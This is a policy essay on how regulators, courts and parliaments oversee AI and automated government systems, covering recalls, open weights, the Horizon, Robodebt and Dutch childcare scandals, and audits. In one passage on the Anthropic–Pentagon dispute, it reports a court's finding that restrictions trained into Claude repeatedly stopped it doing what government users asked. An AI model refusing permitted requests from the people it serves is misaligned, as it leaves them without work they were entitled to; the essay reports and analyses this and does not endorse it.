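National authorities, rather than the AI Office, supervise most high-risk systems. Once the rules apply, an authority that finds a system in breach can order its provider to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days at most. The rules might not apply to the welfare agency's present system until 2030, and a regulator that wanted to stop it sooner would have to rely on another law.

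A regulator has already used data-protection law to stop a major AI service. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, which it could do without a judge's permission, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI made changes quickly because it wanted its customers back. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training.

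### Who has to persuade whom

American proposals differ on whether the government or the developer should have to go to court. In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain advanced models it judged unsafe. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the developer could then challenge the decision in federal court. As of mid-September, the senators had not published a text, and the extent of the government's power was still under discussion. Klobuchar wanted developers to test their models with government experts. The draft would also override state AI laws.

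Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would shift the burden of proof to the government. The government could block a model only after convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The difference matters most during the dispute. Under the Senate draft, a model would presumably stay off the market unless the developer persuaded a judge, while under Anthropic's draft it would stay on sale until the government persuaded one. The developer also has most of the evidence about its own model, so officials who had to make their case first might lose because they had not yet seen the relevant tests. Requiring harm to be imminent would exclude even serious harm that builds up slowly.

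There are good reasons to involve a court early. A wrongly blocked developer could lose months to its competitors, and a judge who reviewed the order a year later couldn't restore that time. Officials might also use the power against a company whose politics they disliked.

American safety law contains both approaches. If the FDA finds a reasonable probability that a medical device will cause serious harm or death, the agency can order the maker to stop distributing it immediately. The maker can have a hearing within ten days, after which the agency can turn the order into a recall. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which oversees most household goods, usually has to win a formal hearing before it can force a company to recall a product. It began a case against Amazon in July 2021 over products including carbon monoxide detectors that failed to sound, and issued its final order in January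 2025. The delay could have been much more harmful if Amazon had not already stopped selling the products and warned buyers.

For frontier models, the FDA's approach seems better. A regulator could stop a release immediately on written evidence, but the order would lapse after two weeks unless a judge extended it. The public would be protected while the judge considered the case, and the developer would not have to wait years for an answer. This approach would also suit the Commission's interim measures, since the implementing regulation sets no fixed limit on how long they can last.

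### Making an order work

Even after winning in court, a regulator can fail to stop a system because it doesn't know where all the copies are. A provider may run a model on its own machines while cloud companies also host it, as with Claude 3 Haiku, and customers may have made modified versions. An order should require the provider to list every host, business customer and known modified version, and should bind the hosts directly where the law allows.

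Notifying customers is hard even when the product is a physical object. In June 2021 Philips recalled millions of breathing machines because foam inside them could break down and be inhaled. Nine months later the FDA ordered the company to notify patients again, because many still didn't know about the recall. AI providers could notify their customers more reliably, since every request to a hosted model comes from an account, but they often don't know who uses the products their customers build on the model.

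An order is harder to avoid if it covers a use and not just one model version. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, America's consumer-protection agency, accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. The settlement barred Rite Aid from using the technology for surveillance for five years, so switching to another supplier's software would not have got around the ban.

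People who depend on a system need a replacement if it is withdrawn. Philips told users of its ventilators not to stop treatment before speaking to a doctor, because losing the machine could be more dangerous than the foam. The same problem can arise with software. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries, and found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days after OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. Output then recovered, while Italians made more use of tools for getting around online blocks.

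For the welfare agency, switching off the system overnight could do more immediate damage than leaving it on. The agency receives about 800 claims each working day, and its 16 caseworkers can each handle 50 with the system. If they could handle only 20 each without it, the backlog would grow by 480 claims a day and reach 9,600 after four weeks. In the same four weeks, the faulty system would wrongly refuse about 320 people. A better order would let the system keep approving claims but send every proposed refusal to a caseworker, and would set a deadline for replacing the system.

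People's reliance on a dangerous system doesn't justify leaving it in place. Regulators should require important deployers to maintain a fallback before anything goes wrong, such as an earlier approved version or enough trained staff to work without the system. If the agency practised working without the system for a day each year, both it and the regulator would know how many claims its caseworkers could handle.

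The regulator also needs proof that the provider has complied. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which made a photo-storage app, to delete facial recognition models built from its users' pictures and to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. False statements carry penalties, but the regulator still has to trust the company. Attestation and reruns of sample requests can help show that an approved replacement is running, but they can't show that every copy of the old model has been deleted.

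A regulator can narrow this uncertainty by sending test requests through ordinary customer accounts, checking the hosts' records and interviewing the engineers who carried out the order. These checks should usually be enough for a commercial service, because a company can hardly sell access to a withdrawn model for long without some customer noticing.

### Models that anyone can download

Recall is much harder once a developer has published a model's weights. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own hardware, so the developer can't cut off access by closing an account. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers. About a week later someone posted the weights for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies kept spreading. In 2024 Runway deleted its page for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, but other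 users had copies and put them back online.

A simple calculation shows why the number of copies matters. If k people hold independent copies and each deletes theirs with probability q, the chance that every copy disappears is

q^k

If five commercial hosts are each 99% likely to comply, the chance that all of them do is about 95%. With 1,000 people who are each as likely to comply, it is about 0.004%. A recall that reaches 99% of cars removes roughly 99% of the danger, but a single remaining copy of a model can be duplicated thousands of times in an afternoon.

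An order can still reduce the use of an open model. Hugging Face can remove the weights, cloud companies can refuse to run them, and a regulator can forbid hospitals and banks to use them. Most people will not go to the trouble of running a large model themselves. These measures work reasonably well against careless use, such as a hospital relying on a model that misreads scans, but they do little against someone who wants the model to help with an attack and can also remove its safeguards.

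Open weights have advantages for oversight too. Outside researchers can examine them without the developer's permission, and a welfare agency that holds its own copy doesn't lose its system when a supplier closes. For most models, these benefits may well outweigh the loss of control. But if a model could cause catastrophic harm in the wrong hands, a regulator can reliably stop it only before anyone publishes the weights.

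## Courts

A regulator can decline to investigate a system, but a court generally has to decide a case brought by someone with the right to sue. People harmed by a system can therefore challenge it even when the regulator is short of staff or doesn't want to act.

Courts can compel disclosure about an AI system in use, for example by ordering a welfare agency to give its logs to a claimant it refused. They can also rule the agency's use of the system unlawful, award damages, and supervise a remedy for years by enforcing an order that requires outside checks. Disclosure usually comes first, because a claimant who can't see how the system works will struggle to prove that it harmed her.

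### The Post Office and Horizon

From 1999 the UK's state-owned Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, who ran most branches as small businesses, had to repay any shortfall in their accounts. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money and often prosecuted. English law allows private prosecutions, so the Post Office investigated and prosecuted the alleged thefts itself, although it was also the supposed victim.

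A change in the law had just made such cases easier to win. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly before using its output as evidence. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office wanted this rule removed because prosecutions might fail on technical requirements. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997, and this took effect in 2000. Courts then presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Between 1999 and 2015, they convicted more than 900 subpostmasters on evidence from a system that was not working correctly.

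Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that a defendant could rebut the presumption only with evidence that she was unlikely to get without access to the system. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, asked repeatedly for data about Horizon's faults before her trial in 2010. The judges let the trial go ahead without most of it, and she went to prison while pregnant.

The presumption also leads courts to mistake the reliability of a system for the reliability of a disputed entry. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts 50 times a year, and the software creates a false shortfall once in every 10,000 balances. It is right 99.99% of the time but still produces 50 false shortfalls a year. If 100 subpostmasters a year steal, a third of the people with unexplained shortfalls are innocent.

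A civil case exposed the faults in Horizon. Led by the former subpostmaster Alan Bates, 555 claimants sued the Post Office. Suing together let them pay for experts whom none could have afforded alone. The Post Office at first resisted handing over Fujitsu's log of known errors. Once the experts had it, they could trace particular shortfalls to particular bugs. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the original version of Horizon had not been remotely robust, and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. A tamper-evident log would have made such alterations detectable.

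Halfway through the case, the Post Office tried to have Fraser removed for apparent bias. He refused to step aside, and Sir Peter Coulson, an appeal judge, refused the Post Office permission to appeal. A new judge would have meant more delay, which the state-owned Post Office could bear much more easily than the claimants. *Coulson persuaded not to speak out over Post Office slur* (Rose, 2026) describes a later suggestion that Coulson had backed Fraser because they were friends.

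The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, but about £46 million went to legal costs and the investors who had funded the case, leaving roughly £21,000 per claimant. Government compensation schemes have since paid out more than £1 billion. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose Horizon's problems. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024, since separate appeals would have taken years.

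Some cases are still unresolved. Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (2026) describes a dispute in June over convictions based on Capture, an older Post Office system. In July the benefits department was still delaying its review of about 100 prosecutions of subpostmasters, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

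Reform of the presumption has been slow too. The Ministry of Justice asked for views in January 2025 in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) contains Baroness Chakrabarti's February 2026 proposal to bring back section 69, so that prosecutors would have to reasonably demonstrate that their hardware and software were reliable. Hansard shows that by March peers were discussing changes to court rules instead, and one complained that these would leave the presumption in place.

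AI makes it harder to defend the presumption that computers work correctly. *Computer-Generated Evidence*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, observes that an AI system's output may vary even when the input does not, so rerunning a case may prove little. But it also opposes reversing the presumption, because parties would waste court time proving the accuracy of every routine printout. A sensible compromise would be to let a party rely on the presumption only after disclosing the system's version, known faults and change history. Defendants could then find out whether they had grounds for a challenge, and parties would not have to call experts to prove that routine records, such as those from a cash machine, were accurate.

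### Explanations and the burden of proof

European law now gives claimants more help. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. She asked how the check had worked. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled that data-protection law entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand.

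Sending the person a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that the company might explain how far the result would have changed with different personal data. A refused welfare claimant, for example, could learn that the system would have approved her if she had worked regular hours. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the material to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides what the person may see. National law can't automatically rule out disclosure when a trade secret is at stake.

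This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. The welfare agency might argue that a caseworker makes the final decision, but the same court held in 2023 that a credit score counts as an automated decision if the company using the score relies heavily on it. Also, an accurate explanation of one person's refusal may not reveal a pattern across 4,000 refusals.

The new Product Liability Directive goes further for people seeking compensation. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and is due to apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Claimants still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but they get help with each step.

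Suppose a diagnostic system misses a patient's stroke and she sues the manufacturer. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results, but only what is necessary and proportionate. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

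The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if, even after disclosure, technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. This is nearly the reverse of Horizon, where the party without access to the system had to show what was wrong with it.

The directive's main gap is that it doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination. It lets people claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost personal data. A welfare claimant who lost only money would have to rely on national law. A second proposed directive would have helped people sue over other AI harms, but the European Commission decided in 2025 to withdraw it.

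### What three courts could see

Judges often have to rule on a system that its owner won't explain. Three well-known courts faced this problem and treated the secrecy differently.

In the Netherlands, the authorities used a system called SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud, based on combined data from several government bodies. Civil society groups sued, and the state refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators because people might adapt their behaviour. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life because it lacked sufficient safeguards for such an intrusion. The judges could not check whether SyRI discriminated, so they did not find that it did.

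The Houston school district in Texas used a statistical model owned by the company SAS to score teachers by their pupils' test results, and could dismiss those with low scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers* (2017), the district conceded that a teacher could not independently verify her score. Correcting one error could change other teachers' scores, so the district would not rerun the analysis. The judge rejected most of the teachers' claims but let their claim of unfair procedure go to trial. The district then settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify.

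A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a report from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rated him a high risk for reoffending. Loomis challenged the use of the report and lost in *State v. Loomis* (2016). The state's supreme court could see his answers and scores, but not how the company weighted them. It allowed judges to keep using COMPAS as long as the score did not determine the sentence and came with written warnings, including one about possible bias against minority offenders.

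| Case | What the court could see | What it decided |
|---|---|---|
| SyRI | The law and a general description, but not the model or its indicators | The law behind SyRI was unlawful |
| *Houston* | Scores and a general account of the method, plus the district's admission that teachers could not verify them | The claim of unfair procedure could go to trial |
| *Loomis* | Questionnaire answers and scores, but not the weights | Judges could keep using the tool, with warnings |

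The results differed partly because of who had to persuade the court. The Dutch state had to justify an intrusion into private life, and its secrecy weakened its case. Loomis had to show that the score had made his sentencing unfair, which the company's secrecy made harder. The Wisconsin warnings are also a weak safeguard, since people often defer to automated advice even when told to check it. The judge in Houston handled trade secrets better. SAS could keep its code secret, but the district had to stop basing dismissals on the scores if that secrecy made fair dismissals impossible.

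### Twenty-year orders

Some remedies need supervision long after the case ends. The US Federal Trade Commission often settles privacy cases with an order that lasts 20 years. The company typically has to run a privacy or security programme and have an outside assessor examine it every two years. If the company breaks the order, the government can ask a federal court for penalties, which can now exceed $50,000 per violation.

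Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 and hired PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) as its assessor. PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively in the two years to February 2017. But Facebook had learned in December 2015 that an app developer had passed users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The company later estimated that the data might have covered 87 million people. The FTC alleged in 2019 that Facebook had been violating the order during these years.

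The assessor could approve Facebook while this was happening because its report was an opinion on the company's own description of its controls. Megan Gray, a privacy lawyer, argued in 2018 that such assessments are much weaker than the word "audit" suggests, because they can rest largely on what management asserts. This kind of assessment is close to the bottom of the AI Assurance Levels.

Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019, and a judge approved a new 20-year order in 2020. The new assessor must gather and test evidence independently instead of relying mainly on management's word, and only an independent committee of the board can remove it. The FTC said the assessor soon found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. That suggests the changes helped, although Facebook still pays the assessor.

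A 20-year order on a company's conduct can outlast several governments and dozens of model versions, but to enforce it the FTC still needs staff who read the assessments and are willing to go back to court.

Orders can also require a company to delete a model, as the FTC's order against Everalbum did. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' consent. In 2023 the doorbell company Ring agreed to delete models derived from customers' videos that its staff had viewed unlawfully. Deletion removes the benefit of breaking the law, which a fine may not do if the model is profitable enough.

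Judges will probably hesitate to order this for a frontier model, because the model may have cost billions of dollars and only a tiny part of its training data may be unlawful. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors and to destroy its pirated copies of books, but it could keep its models.

### Two courts review the Pentagon

Courts can check both a company and its overseer. In 2026, two American courts considered the same dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, and reached opposite results.

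The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to lift its bans on using them for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He issued the formal designation on 3 March under two statutes, and challenges under each must be filed in a different court.

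Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled on 27 August 2026, in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, that the designation under the first statute was unlawful. The department's whole rationale was in a four-page memo written one business day after Hegseth's announcement. The memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model, and the department did not rebut it.

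Lin also found that the memo came from the official who was negotiating with Anthropic, although the rules required a risk assessment from the department's intelligence chief. The record contained no discussion of milder measures. The day after the designation, the negotiating official told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the department was retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, but accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

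The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, handled the second statute in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). In April, three judges declined to suspend the designation because they did not want to manage the military's choice of AI supplier during a conflict. They also ordered both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery.

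On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the department's exclusion of Anthropic by two votes to one. The majority noted that restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A disagreement about a military operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation.

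The wording of the statutes explains part of the difference. The statute at issue in California concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system, while the one in Washington more broadly covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The courts' technical findings are also compatible, since a company that can't change a delivered model can still train the next version to refuse more requests.

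In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer, who supports the government, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. An article in Just Security argues that courts should defer if the department judges Claude unsuitable for an operation, but examine the decision more closely if the department uses a security label as punishment. Lin's ruling relied mostly on dates, emails and missing steps, which judges can assess without understanding how a language model works.

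The appeals judges faced a harder technical question and largely deferred. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" during argument. That opacity is a reason for caution about any AI supplier, and in the California case the department conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other black-box models.

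Miller (2026) reports in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* that the department had also reviewed its designation in June and upheld it. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed similar rulings before. The exclusion was still in force in mid-November.

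### The limits of lawsuits

Courts usually act after the harm has happened, sometimes decades after. According to Hansard, Lord Beamish told the House of Lords about a postmistress whom the Post Office prosecuted in 1998 and who received the letter overturning her conviction in February 2026. Anthropic, which could afford a large legal team from the first day, got its first final ruling less than six months after the designation. Few people harmed by an AI system can afford such a team.

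Cost also determines which cases reach a judge. Suppose each wrong refusal by the welfare agency costs a claimant $2,000, and expert evidence about the system costs $50,000. No claimant has a financial reason to sue alone, although the 4,000 people wrongly refused in a year have lost $8 million between them. Group claims solve this problem, but the outside investors who fund them may take much of the compensation, as happened to Bates and his fellow claimants.

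A ruling may also change little beyond the case. The Houston settlement bound only one school district, so others could keep using similar scores. An agency can pay the few people who sue and keep the system running for everyone else, much as Australian officials continued the Robodebt scheme after losing individual cases. Claimants should therefore ask the court to rule on the use of the system as well as on their own refusals.

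Judges also have to rely on others for expertise, usually the parties. In *Loomis*, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem, yet her colleagues had turned down its developer's request to submit a brief. Judges can appoint neutral experts but seldom do. Probable Futures, a research project led by Northumbria University, warns that training judges in new technologies can be expensive and that reforms need a budget for it.

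Regulators can make up for some of what courts lack by inspecting a system before anyone sues, preserving the evidence and publishing findings that claimants can use. Under the Product Liability Directive, a patient hurt by a diagnostic system could use a regulator's finding that the system broke safety rules to help establish a presumption that it was defective, without the judge having to work out how the model had failed.

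## Parliaments and public inquiries

A court ruling usually binds only the parties, but a parliament can change the rules for everyone at once, as the British Parliament did when it overturned most of the Horizon convictions. Parliaments also write the laws that regulators enforce, set regulators' budgets, and question the ministers responsible. These powers matter most when the government itself deploys the system. In the Netherlands and Australia, legislators questioned automated welfare enforcement for years before their governments stopped it.

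### Powers after a law has passed

A parliament can use its annual budget vote to refuse to pay for an AI system, fund more inspectors, or attach conditions to the money. Its committees can hold hearings, and many can compel people to testify and hand over documents, which committees of the US Congress do by subpoena. A public audit office examines the government's work on parliament's behalf all year round and reports what it finds.

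Parliaments can also review a law after passing it. British government departments normally publish an assessment of a new Act three to five years after it passes, and a committee can then investigate further. An expiry date, or sunset clause, is a stronger check because the law lapses unless legislators renew it.

All these tools depend on what legislators can find out. In the welfare agency's accounts, 4,000 wrong refusals at $2,000 each would appear as a saving of $8 million. A budget committee that saw only the totals might well praise the agency for its efficiency.

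### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays parents an advance that covers part of their childcare costs, depending on their income. After news reports in 2013 about Bulgarian gangs claiming Dutch benefits, parliament demanded tougher fraud checks.

That year the tax office introduced a model, trained on earlier cases, that gave each application a risk score. Officials then checked the highest-scoring applications. Low income raised the score. NL Times' *At least 25 Dutch municipalities using algorithms to profile residents* (2021) reports that the tax office also used dual nationality as a sign of likely fraud. In 2020 the Dutch data-protection authority found that the model had considered whether applicants were Dutch, and called this discriminatory. According to Amnesty International, officials had to look for problems in an application without being told why it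 had scored high.

A high score did so much damage because of the rule officials then applied. Suppose childcare cost a family €10,000, of which the benefit covered €9,000 and the parents owed €1,000. If the parents could document only €800 of their share, the tax office demanded the full €9,000 back. It also accused many parents of intent or gross negligence, which barred them from repaying in affordable instalments, and families lost homes and jobs because paperwork was missing.

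The scandal came to light slowly. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman concluded that the tax office had treated more than 200 families unfairly and should compensate them. Two members of parliament, Renske Leijten and Pieter Omtzigt, kept asking questions and received incomplete answers, while journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws published leaked documents. Parliament did not learn until 2020 that Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax office, had written a memo in March 2017 saying that the office had acted wrongly and should pay compensation.

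In November 2020 a Dutch parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials under oath. Its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, concluded a month later that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee also blamed parliament for passing a law that left no room for individual circumstances, and the administrative courts for upholding the tax office's harsh reading of it. The government resigned in January 2021, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte returned to office after the election.

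The tax office stopped using the model, and repayments must now be proportionate. The government promised each victim at least €30,000 and has since recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims. It also agreed to stop using one of its main reasons for withholding documents from parliament, that they contained officials' personal views on policy.

### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency used to compare people's reported earnings with tax records and have staff investigate the differences. Under the scheme later known as Robodebt, which began in 2015, a computer did most of this work, and the agency went from handling about 20,000 cases a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

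The tax office knew people's earnings for a year, or for a period reported by an employer, but benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight. The system divided the total evenly across the fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13. She correctly reported no earnings while on benefits. The calculation would run as follows:

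1. Her yearly earnings are 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000.
2. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 a fortnight.
3. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar above A$100, she appears to have been overpaid 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$450 each fortnight.
4. Over 13 fortnights on benefits, this produces a debt of A$5,850.

She owed nothing. Averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings, but people who move in and out of work are the most likely to claim benefits. She could get the debt cancelled by producing payslips, sometimes from years earlier. If she didn't, the agency treated the average as proof and could add a 10% recovery fee.

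Officials received several warnings. In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the social services department advised that averaging did not fit the law. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that an average could not by itself establish a debt. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so the scheme continued for everyone else. The same year, a Senate committee called for the scheme to be suspended. In 2018 an outside law firm also concluded that the method was unlawful, but the department left the advice in draft.

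The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, days before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. It had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It repaid about A$750 million, cancelled the rest, and agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to a further A$475 million settlement.

In August 2022, a new government appointed a Royal Commission, an independent inquiry with power to compel evidence. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She found that Scott Morrison, who had taken the proposal to cabinet as social services minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled. Morrison, later prime minister, rejected the finding. In a sealed chapter, Holmes referred several people for possible civil or criminal action. Her 57 recommendations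 included creating a body to monitor and audit automated decisions and giving independent experts access to the rules and algorithms behind them.

### Why routine oversight missed both

Neither scandal depended on technology that outsiders couldn't understand. The Robodebt calculation was simple arithmetic, and the Dutch repayment rule didn't need a computer. In each country, a government lawyer had identified the central fault years before the scheme ended. Legislators did not have the lawyers' advice, which would have helped much more than better explanations of the software. Australian ministers refused to give a Senate committee their legal advice, and Holmes found that officials had misled the ombudsman who investigated Robodebt in 2017.

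Appeals did little to correct either scheme. Australian officials could lose a case at the tribunal and leave the scheme unchanged, and the highest Dutch administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Both governments also had a financial incentive to continue. The Australian government had counted the expected debts as savings, and the Dutch tax office's extra fraud checks were supposed to pay for themselves.

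Many legislators had asked for a crackdown, so they had their own reasons not to look closely. They were also hearing from people whom officials had already described as probable cheats.

An independent auditor could have found the problem by checking a small random sample. If one debt in five was wrong, recalculating 14 debts would have given a 96% chance of finding at least one error. The auditor would have needed to compare each debt with the person's payslips and the statute. An auditor who checked only whether the computer had divided by 26 correctly would have passed every file.

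### An audit office examines nine algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which is an audit office despite its name, has examined systems in use. In *Understanding algorithms* (2021), it found that ministers needed to scrutinise complex automated systems better. It also published a framework for auditing them. *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, an article in a journal for public auditors, explains that few guidelines existed at the time.

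The framework covers four practical subjects, all of which involve ethical questions. Auditors check whether an organisation has a clear purpose for the algorithm and has named someone responsible for it. They check whether the model and its data are suitable and tested for bias. They also check whether the organisation complies with privacy law and whether it has basic computer security, such as controls on who can log in and who can change the software.

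The auditors applied the framework to nine algorithms in *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). Some were simple tools, such as one that sends traffic fines to the right address, while others partly automated decisions on housing benefit. The police had not checked for bias in a system that predicts where crimes are likely to occur.

The Netherlands Court of Audit examined the effects of abandoning an algorithm as well as the dangers of using one. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

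Nine systems are too few to show how common such faults are across the government, and the auditors did not choose them at random. In a broader but less detailed second study in 2024, the auditors asked 70 organisations about their use of AI. The organisations reported 433 AI systems that they used or had used, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. Dutch News' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that 120 were in regular use and 167 were experiments. The organisations had not properly assessed about half of the systems for risks, and only 5% were in the government's public register of algorithms.

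The Dutch data-protection authority warned in 2024 that government agencies still widely used discriminatory algorithms, according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). In February 2026, Dutch News' *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reported that the probation service's algorithms had made faulty predictions of whether prisoners would reoffend.

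The audit office can't order an agency to fix anything, so its influence depends on parliament. But it audits every ministry's annual report, including how the ministry runs its operations (Irrgang, 2021, *Speech Ewout Irrgang, Vice-President Netherlands Court of Audit*). A minister who ignores a finding about an algorithm can therefore expect the auditors to return the next year, whereas a special inquiry usually dissolves once it has reported.

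### The Office of Technology Assessment

Legislators also need people who can tell them whether an expert witness is right. Congress depended heavily on the executive branch for technical advice, so in 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, governed the office. Its staff of about 200 drew on outside experts and published some 750 studies, which usually set out several policy options without recommending one.

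Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections and wanted to show they would cut Congress's own spending first. They ended funding for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995, when the office cost about $22 million a year, around 1% of the legislative budget. Critics said its studies took too long and duplicated the work of other bodies. Some Republicans also distrusted it because of its sceptical reports on President Reagan's missile-defence plan.

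After the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) closed, Congress relied on the National Academies, the Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The GAO began a trial of technology assessments in 2002 and set up a larger science and technology team in 2019. That year, a study that Congress had requested from the National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening these bodies rather than reviving the OTA.

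The best evidence of the OTA's value comes from particular decisions. In 1983 it reviewed research on lie detectors and found little support for using them to screen employees. Legislators drew on the review when they banned most private employers from doing so in 1988. Supporters credit the office with saving hundreds of millions of dollars by questioning a plan to replace the Social Security Administration's computers. These examples show that Congress used the work, but nobody knows how it would have voted without it.

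Studies by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) often took more than a year, which is too slow for AI, so a revived office would also need to produce short technical briefings. Senator Chris Van Hollen has called for one that is independent of the executive branch (Giella 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the OTA, so it would only have to fund the office and appoint its board.

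### Rival committees in the new Congress

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from 3 January 2027, which will give them the power to issue subpoenas. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the investigations that lawmakers have promised, including one into the chipmaker Nvidia and the Commerce Department. Lawmakers disagree about which committee should oversee AI.

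Several senators want a select committee, a panel set up for a particular subject. In September, Senator Ruben Gallego asked for one with members and leaders from both parties, subpoena power and a duty to recommend legislation (Senator Gallego's office, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). Senator Ben Ray Luján made a similar call that month (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). In a letter of 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a committee that would complement the existing ones (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026).

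Van Hollen prefers a joint committee of both chambers, partly because AI falls within the work of every standing Senate committee. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, also supports a joint committee in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026), mainly because of the danger of AI systems automating AI research.

In the US House, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu lead a push for a select committee on AI with subpoena power. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, is open to the idea, but that Democrats on committees that already oversee AI may resist it.

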